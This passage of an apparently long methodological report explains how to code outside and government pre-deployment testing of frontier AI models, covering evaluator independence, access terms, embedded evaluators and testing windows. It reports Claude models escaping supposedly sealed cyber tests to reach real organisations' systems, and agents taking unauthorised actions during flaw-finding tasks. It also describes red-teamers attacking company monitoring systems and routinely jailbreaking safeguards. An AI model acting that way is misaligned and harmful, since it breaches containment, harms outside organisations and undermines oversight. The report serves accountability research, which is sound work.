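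Four questions cover most of what matters. These are the answers for three releases of 2025:

| Question | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI offers payment; some evaluators decline | Not stated | Google |
| Who chooses the methods? | The evaluators | Not stated | The evaluators |
| Who approves publication? | OpenAI, for tests before release | Anthropic reviews and may redact | Not stated |
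| Who writes the developer's summary? | OpenAI; evaluators check the facts | Anthropic | Google |

For all three models, the developer wrote the summary that most readers see. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google's staff went further. They received the outside groups' raw data and rated the severity of the harms themselves. The sheet therefore needs a fifth question about who judged the results.

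OpenAI also told the institute that evaluators may publish without approval if they run their tests independently on the released model. This permission adds little, since anyone with an account can test a released model.

Developers may influence outside evaluators more through access than through payment, though payment gets the most attention. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. Even evaluators who take no money need the developer to give them access to its next model. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

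A report on the Hugging Face attack gives unusually direct evidence that concern about future access can influence evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the attack for the report, which OpenAI partly redacted. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls. A coding sheet would record the publication and the redactions, but not this influence.

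Disclosure of these terms has improved since the *Audit Cards* sample. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. The restrictions count against the test's independence, but disclosing them counts in favour of METR's reporting, so independence and reporting need separate columns. Otherwise an evaluator that discloses a restriction will score worse than one that does not.

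### Criticism, and the developers' reasons

In its July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing", but gave it only a C+. A key finding was that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", and the Institute recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit. The Index scores independent review of a company's own safety evaluations separately from external testing. The distinction is useful because a company can invite many outsiders to test a model without letting any of them check its own conclusions.

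Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works with several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Developers' staff also have to spend time setting up access, supervising it and answering questions. Anthropic said that its early work with METR required significant science and engineering support from its own staff.

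The paper replies that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, audit trails, supervised document rooms and a single liaison. It concludes that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. This argument is persuasive for access through an API, where the weights stay on the developer's servers, but less so for people who work inside the company, because no technical control can remove what they have learned.

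### Reviews, pilots and a halt in 2026

A count of tests per release would miss much of the new outside work in 2026. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its assessment of the section on automated research, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The second version anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. According to METR's list of its work, one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

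METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers whole companies and assesses the risk from AI agents used inside them, so the work may not correspond to any release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

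METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test its internal monitoring. The researchers saw code and documentation, were escorted on site and used devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Whether an evaluator may disclose redactions should have its own column, because without that right readers can't tell a complete report from a redacted one.

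Even disclosed redactions can make an outside organisation's work harder to check. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on interviews with staff and internal data that included scores for unreleased models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

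These projects include some of the deepest access outsiders have had, but adding them to the count for a particular model would inflate that count. They belong in a second table, with one row per project and columns for company, period and subject.

Outside testing can also stop for a while. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models on 23 July 2026 and later resumed them. That summer it disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed cyber tests and got into real organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Pausing tests that might break into someone else's computers can be the safer choice, so a gap in those weeks isn't necessarily a sign of worse practice. The event log should include the dates of the halt, and the coder should check whether each release from that period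 had its external cyber tests before the halt, after it or not at all.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) builds on METR's point that testing just before release can come too late. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which an evaluator who receives only the final checkpoint can't examine.

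Publication rights soon became disputed. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

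Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. Simply counting three evaluators would miss large differences in their rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. The third adds employee-like access. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio in the first.

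OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives further limits on Apollo's access. Comparing Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic shows how far two "embedded" arrangements can differ:

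| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for security, feasibility or intellectual property |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees; others only after OpenAI is told |
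| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* is the source for the detail about Anthropic's staff. It also reports that METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

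METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its terms can be compared directly. It has general access at Anthropic, while the first phase of its work at OpenAI is limited to misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, though METR sets its own priorities within that limit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Transluce's task as finding gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after the main training.

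Goodfire's case shows why access and independence need separate scores. It will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which sounds like the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues couldn't find for any closed model in January. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, Goodfire has the deepest technical access in the programme but is among the least independent participants.

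Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

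Outside evaluators' written rights to talk to staff may not be enough if staff are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

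Anthropic's programme still leaves its evaluator, Accenture, with financial ties to the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. The two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet.

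For each pledge, the coder should record the dates of the promise, the signed agreement, the start of access and the first published report. Anthropic had given METR access by 15 October. OpenAI had signed agreements with its four assessors by 16 November, but Apollo hadn't said when its pilot would begin. The coder should also record whether the access is comparable to an employee's. On the published terms, the answer is yes for METR at Anthropic and no for Apollo at OpenAI.

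## Measuring testing by government institutes

Government institutes, like the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly depend on developers' consent. Their tests need a separate sheet because they can use knowledge that private evaluators lack. The AI Security Institute points out that state bodies can draw on national security information when they assess risks. The institutes can also keep their findings secret, so a public count of their tests may be much lower than the number they ran.

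### What to record for each test

As with private evaluators, each institute gets its own row for each release it tests, so a joint test by two institutes gets two rows. The coder records the institute, the version and domains tested, and whether the test took place before or after the first outside access.

The safeguards column records whether the developer left the safeguards on, reduced them or removed them for the capability tests. Testing the safeguards themselves counts as a domain, and an institute may test both capabilities and safeguards on the same model.

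The publication column has three values: the institute published its results, the developer summarised them, or a public source only mentioned the test. If more than one applies, the coder enters the most complete account and its date. Each domain needs its own entry in this column because an institute may publish its cyber results and withhold its biological ones.

Agreements between institutes and developers go in a separate list. An agreement makes testing possible but doesn't show that any took place.

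### The institutes and their first agreements

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute after the first global AI safety summit, in November 2023. The US founded an institute of the same name that year, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI's core work stayed largely the same, so each institute should keep one identifier across both names.

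The two governments agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The US institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August.

UK AISI was already testing unreleased models by then. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the company had worked with the institute on a pre-deployment test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. His post gives no results, so on its own it counts as a mention. In a review of its first year, UK AISI said it had reported results for four language models and conducted "several" pre-deployment tests. "Several" is not an exact number, so the coder should enter only the tests that a source ties to a named model.

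### The two joint tests of 2024

The institutes published two joint evaluations late that year, both unusually full accounts of government testing. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the first three. The institutes shared their findings with each developer before release and published them 28 days after release for Sonnet and 13 days after for o1.

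The technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes how staff tested the model. They first ran the tests on a separate set of practice tasks and checked the results for anything that might be limiting its performance. They then adjusted the prompts and the test environment before running the full set. In the agent tasks, the model received a description of the task and its tools, reasoned in writing, and proposed an action. The test software carried out the action and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, Python and, for cyber tasks, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

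Each institute compared the new model with several others already on the market:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet (best comparison model) | o1 (best comparison model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| "Apprentice"-level cyber tasks | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
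| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the 40 public challenges, scores of 32.5% and 35% differ by one challenge, and the standard error in that range is about seven percentage points. The o1 result on the same challenges is more informative, because o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

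The table also has inconsistent scores for the same models. In December, the institutes compared o1 with the upgraded Sonnet and the three models they had compared Sonnet with in November. None of those four scored above 36% on the apprentice tasks in November, but the best of them scored 46% in December. The upgraded Sonnet's machine-learning score fell from 57% to at most 49% over the same month. The institutes may have changed their agents, their scoring or the number of attempts, but NIST doesn't explain the differences in its summaries. Scores from two government reports therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line, even when the tests appear to be the same, and comparisons within a report are safer.

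In biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category except questions about tables in research papers. With bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools also improved o1's results, particularly on sequence questions. UK AISI withheld its biological findings for both models, so its biology entries are marked "only mentioned", while its cyber entries are marked "published by the institute".

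Sonnet's safeguards performed poorly in both institutes' tests. US AISI got past them in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and could also routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes considered these results consistent with earlier research on other models.

The institutes tested a pre-deployment version of Sonnet and warned that an updated version might give different results. They also spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so they may have understated what the model could do. The version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adapted their agents to help it recover from errors, but a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. In the Sonnet report, the institutes included a disclaimer that the findings should not be used as evidence that the model is safe or fit for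 release. Recording a model as "tested by a government institute" therefore shouldn't imply that it passed.

Coders should check government reports as carefully as company ones, because they can also contain errors. The introduction to the Sonnet report dates the release to 22 October 2024, but a later passage gives 10 October. The model's identifier ends in 20241022, which supports the first date.

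The o1 test also involved more agencies than the two named in its title. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institute column should name the lead body, with the others in a note, because counting each agency would record one test as five.

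### Tests named in 2025 and 2026

Later tests are harder to code because most of the evidence is less detailed. Anthropic reports that CAISI and UK AISI each examined several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. The domain is safeguards, the public account is a developer's summary, and the version column needs more than one entry to cover the different versions of the classifiers.

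Of the releases discussed earlier, GPT-5.5 has a developer's summary of a government institute's results. GPT-5 has only mentions of both institutes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has only a mention of UK AISI.

In April 2026, UK AISI published its own evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. The test counts as pre-deployment only if it took place before the first partners had access to the model.

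It is also unclear whether UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. On 4 August 2026, the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 122 runs of tasks that involved searching for software flaws, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's account of the dispute over UK access. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The model had been out since June, so without the dates of the runs, the timing column stays at "not stated". The domain column should have two entries, because the tasks tested hacking ability and the unauthorised actions are evidence about alignment.

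The evidence of government testing is firmer for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a September letter that the institute had tested the model before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The letter alone would count as a mention, but the results of the institute's simulated cyber exercises with the model are also public.

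Here is how the publication column looks for seven entries:

| Release | Institute | Before release? | Fullest public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | UK | Yes | Mention |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | UK and US | Yes | Institutes' report |
| o1 (December 2024) | UK and US | Yes | Institutes' report |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | UK | Not stated | Mention |
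| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | UK and US | Yes | Developer's summary |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | UK | Not stated | Institute's results |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK | Yes | Institute's results |

The last two entries show that UK AISI was still publishing results on named models in 2026. The US institute took part in two of the reports in the table, both published in the last weeks of 2024.

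### The US agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements allow testing before and after release, as well as other research.

Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part. That depends on whether Meta counts as major, since it is not among the five, though it had released Muse Spark the month before. The arrangement is also fragile because it is voluntary and Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis, though some lawmakers have drafted bills to do so.

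NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes CAISI's testing in general terms. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. These facts are too general to fill in the row for any particular model. For example, "frequently" doesn't establish whether a developer reduced or removed safeguards for a particular test, so that cell stays at "not stated" until a source specifies it.

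### The visible share of 40 evaluations

The announcement also gives the best available total, "more than 40 such evaluations" completed by CAISI, including some on state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. If they all took place after the first agreements in August 2024, CAISI averaged at least two a month.

Dividing the evaluations the public can identify by this total gives the visible share:

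visible share = identified evaluations / all completed evaluations

Both numbers must cover the same period, so the calculation excludes Astra and other models tested after 5 May 2026. The sources covered so far identify five releases that the US institute tested under its agreements by that date: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Since the total is more than 40, these five make up slightly less than 12.5% of it. The institute has published reports on only two of them, so the share with full results is at most 5%.

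A complete search of system cards from the period would probably find more than these five. Even if it found twice as many, three-quarters of CAISI's evaluations would remain invisible to the public. CAISI does share information with the public about some models' capabilities, as Gizmodo reports, but these figures suggest that it does so for only a small minority of the models it evaluates.

The share also depends on what "such evaluations" means. The announcement's preceding sentence is about work under the agreements with developers. If the total also includes other work, the numerator should include two more tests: CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek models, published in September 2025, and the US, UK and Singaporean institutes' test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B between October and November 2024. The share would then be seven out of 40, or 17.5%.

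NIST doesn't define what counts as one evaluation either. CAISI might count its work on Anthropic's classifiers as one evaluation, as two because it involved two named models, or as several because it covered several versions of the defence. The numerator here counts releases, but the denominator may count smaller units of work, so some of the missing evaluations may be further tests of models already on the list.

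The biggest difficulty is that the 40 include tests carried out after release, and NIST doesn't give the split. All five identified tests took place before release. If half of the 40 did, the visible share of pre-deployment testing would be 5 out of 20, or 25%. If only ten did, it would be 50%. The public record therefore supports a figure for all of CAISI's evaluations but not for its pre-deployment evaluations alone, and a chart should label the figure as covering all evaluations.

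A dataset of releases has no row for a model that is never released, so a test of that model can't count toward the share of releases that a government institute tested. The coder should record official totals in a separate table, with their dates. When CAISI announces a new total, the increase over 40 and the time elapsed since May will give its rate of testing, even if it names none of the models.

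### The classified US framework

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to share powerful new models with the government before release and set a deadline for a voluntary testing framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details of its contents.

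The framework concerns cyber capabilities. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tests are meant to gauge, before release, what frontier models could do in a cyberattack. A test under the framework should therefore count only as a cyber test, even though CAISI's own work also covers biological and chemical risks.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said that the White House didn't plan to publish its framework for testing AI models and would give details only to participating companies. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials to discuss it, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company's attendance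 at that meeting doesn't show that its models have gone through the tests. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished.

The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a government preview period amount to a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies can't challenge in public. Developers can legally decline to take part, but in June the government had already intervened in the releases of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they would have good reason to think twice before refusing. The criticism is therefore plausible, but hard to test while the terms remain secret.

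Classifying some of this material is reasonable because published tasks could end up in training data and detailed results could help attackers. Those reasons apply less to information about which models the government tested and when. The White House could publish a list of tested models without revealing the tasks.

The dataset needs a column for whether each release went through the framework. The entry will usually be "not stated", which can produce a misleading trend. If more testing moves into classified settings, the number of publicly known tests could fall while the real number rises. A drop in the government column after August 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that testing in the US had decreased.

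### The dispute over British access

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

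De Zoete acknowledged in his letter to the committee that Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Mythos 5.1 therefore gets a firm "no" for UK testing before release. This is one of the few "no" entries in the government column that isn't due to an institute not existing yet. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". This explanation differs from the White House request, but both may be true, so the coder should quote both and leave the cause open.

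UK AISI's test of Astra is consistent with Politico's account, because the request was about order and OpenAI could have complied by letting American agencies test first. To check this, we would need the date each institute received the model in the sheet, and developers rarely give it. The order also affects how long each institute has to test, because the second one may get the model close to its release date.

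The restriction may not have lasted long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Both accounts rely on the Telegraph for the reversal itself, so they count as one source. Neither indicates whether Anthropic then handed over Mythos 5.1, so the entry for testing after release is "not stated".

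The event log should include the request and the reported reversal. The request's start date is uncertain, since the American official described an existing policy and Politico revealed it only in September. A researcher comparing UK AISI's coverage before and after the request should try more than one start date. Few frontier models came out during those weeks, so withholding or sharing even one could change the result greatly.

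### Other governments

A simple count of government tests would give too much weight to the exercise with Singapore. The three institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B, which was already public, on two standard benchmarks of arithmetic and reading comprehension and a third covering 14 languages. NIST notes that participants considered the first two likely saturated but used them anyway, because the purpose was to learn how to test jointly. The exercise belongs in the file as a post-release test with published results, but its domain is "general capability", so it doesn't count towards any dangerous-capability total.

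In the EU, the AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models itself, either to investigate systemic risks or to check compliance when a developer's documents aren't enough. Like an agreement, this power shows only that a test could happen. Developers don't name the AI Office as a tester in their accounts of the releases discussed so far. The entry is "no" for models released before the Commission set up the office in 2024 and "not stated" for later ones.

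Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A completed filing is evidence that someone assessed the service, but it doesn't establish that a state body tested the model. The rules also mainly cover content, not the severe harms that CAISI and UK AISI look for. The coder should therefore record the filing as a regulatory step in a separate column.

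The clearest Chinese case is the state academy's evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-4.6. The only account of it is a mention by Z.ai that gives no results, so the domains and the version tested are "not stated". Z.ai's 2026 survey answer doesn't contradict this account, because it concerned a newer model and a state body can test a model without a commission from the developer.

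## Measuring how long evaluators get

Every outside tester, private or governmental, has to fit its work in between receiving a model and the day customers get it. Published accounts usually sum up that period in a phrase such as "two weeks", which can mean at least four different things:

- **First access to release**: the time from the day the evaluator could first use any version of the model to the first day of outside use.
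- **Days of access**: the days on which the evaluator could use the model. Access can end before release, or stop and restart.
- **Active work**: the days the evaluator spent preparing, running and analysing its tests.
- **Time with the final checkpoint**: the days the evaluator had with the version that the developer went on to release.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows how far the time from first access to release can differ from the time spent evaluating. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had access for 28 days before release, 20 of them weekdays. But METR described the evaluation as taking three weeks, or about 15 weekdays. Its window meets the best-known benchmark, 20 business days,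 only if the count runs from first access to release.

Even the figure of 20 depends on whether the coder counts 10 July. A coder who leaves that day out, because METR may have received the model late in the day, would get 19.

METR's days of access are less certain, because METR may not have been able to use GPT-5 in the last week before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to the model was more than two weeks and at most three. That is much closer to the length of METR's work than to the four weeks to release. METR's access may have ended around the time it reported, or OpenAI may have restarted the count with each new checkpoint. If evaluators received early checkpoints first and launch candidates later, as the survey answer suggests, METR must have had even less time with the final checkpoint.

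### A dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a much fuller record for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The release date in the last row comes from OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025).

| November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gains access to the model's reasoning and sends OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7 | METR receives a second checkpoint |
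| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected it and advises METR to re-run its tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 | OpenAI releases the model |

METR says the evaluation took two weeks. The period from the first checkpoint to the preliminary report was 11 days, counting both ends, and nine of those were weekdays. The period from first access to release was 15 days. Before the preliminary report, METR had the final checkpoint for seven days, knew for three of those days that it was final, and had two days left after the warning about the bug. METR collected its results after that warning, except those it says come from an early checkpoint. It may have collected some of them between the preliminary report and publication on 19 November, so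 collecting the main results took a week at most.

Access to the early checkpoint also helped METR evaluate the final model. METR reviewed many of the early checkpoint's failed runs and found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Excluding them raised the final model's estimated time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% success) from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A coder who counted only the time with the final checkpoint would miss this work.

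METR examined the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts, and hopes to cover all its main runs in future evaluations. It also couldn't complete a like-for-like comparison between its own agent software and OpenAI's. METR attributes this partly to infrastructure problems, so extra days might not have been enough to finish it.

The log also gives the time the developer has to act on the results. OpenAI had five days between METR's preliminary report and the release of Codex-Max, six for GPT-5, and three for o1-preview, which METR stopped testing on 9 September 2024. That is enough time to fix a filter, but hardly enough to retrain a model.

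For these reasons, the sheet should store dates instead of durations. It needs the dates of first access, each new checkpoint, last access, delivery of the first results, and release. Anyone can then calculate whichever quantity they prefer. If a source gives only a duration, the coder copies its exact words and records which of the four quantities it seems to describe.

### The published windows

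miclchen has the widest collection of published windows, but drafted it with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it, and asks readers to go to the original sources. It is therefore a list of leads. METR's own log confirms the entry for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, confirms the one for GPT-5.5, and the Future of Life Institute gives the same starting date for UK AISI's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the other entries below rest on miclchen's quotations from system cards and METR reports. The two for GPT-5.6 come from METR and OpenAI directly.

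| Evaluator and developer | Release | Published window | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, OpenAI | o1-preview (September 2024) | 3 to 9 September | First access to end of testing |
| METR, OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| METR, OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 15 days, or "three weeks" | Active work |
| METR, OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Three weeks | Active work |
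| METR, OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Two weeks | Active work |
| METR, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Not stated | Not applicable |
| METR, Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About a week | Active work |
| UK AISI, Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 days | First access to release |
| UK AISI, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 8 days | Testing |
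| UK AISI, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 working days | Unclear |
| CAISI, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | One week | Window that included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| CAISI, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | One week | Unclear |
| SecureBio, OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 2 to 9 April | Access |
| Four red-teaming groups, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | More than a month, from 3 June | Access and testing |

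Some apparent conflicts may result from different units. OpenAI reported that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. Three working weeks contain 15 working days, so both could be right.

The row for the four red-teaming groups shows how much the choice of release date matters. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that these private organisations had access from 3 June 2026 and tested for "more than a month". Access from that date gave them 23 days (17 weekdays) before the preview on 26 June and 36 days (26 weekdays) before the public release on 9 July, so OpenAI's description fits only the later date. The groups were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, so their window doesn't measure how long anyone had to test what the model can do.

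OpenAI's card doesn't say how long the other outside evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol had: METR, UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Irregular. METR lists what OpenAI gave it but not the dates, although it had published a day-by-day log for a smaller release seven months earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* mentions several checkpoints over the assessment period but doesn't date them, so the coder would need to search the full technical report that it summarizes. SecureBio tested the model's biological safeguards only after the limited release, so that test falls outside the window under the main release date used here.

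Publication dates can't fill these gaps. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its evaluation reports. The dates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol match the days those models came out, so they suggest when testing ended but not when it began. METR's report on GPT-4o is dated 7 August 2024, nearly three months after launch, so its date doesn't establish when testing ended either. The list has a report on Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, but none on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos Preview. Those three models aren't in the table because each row needs at least the length of the testing window or its start and end dates.

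### Why pooled windows give false trends

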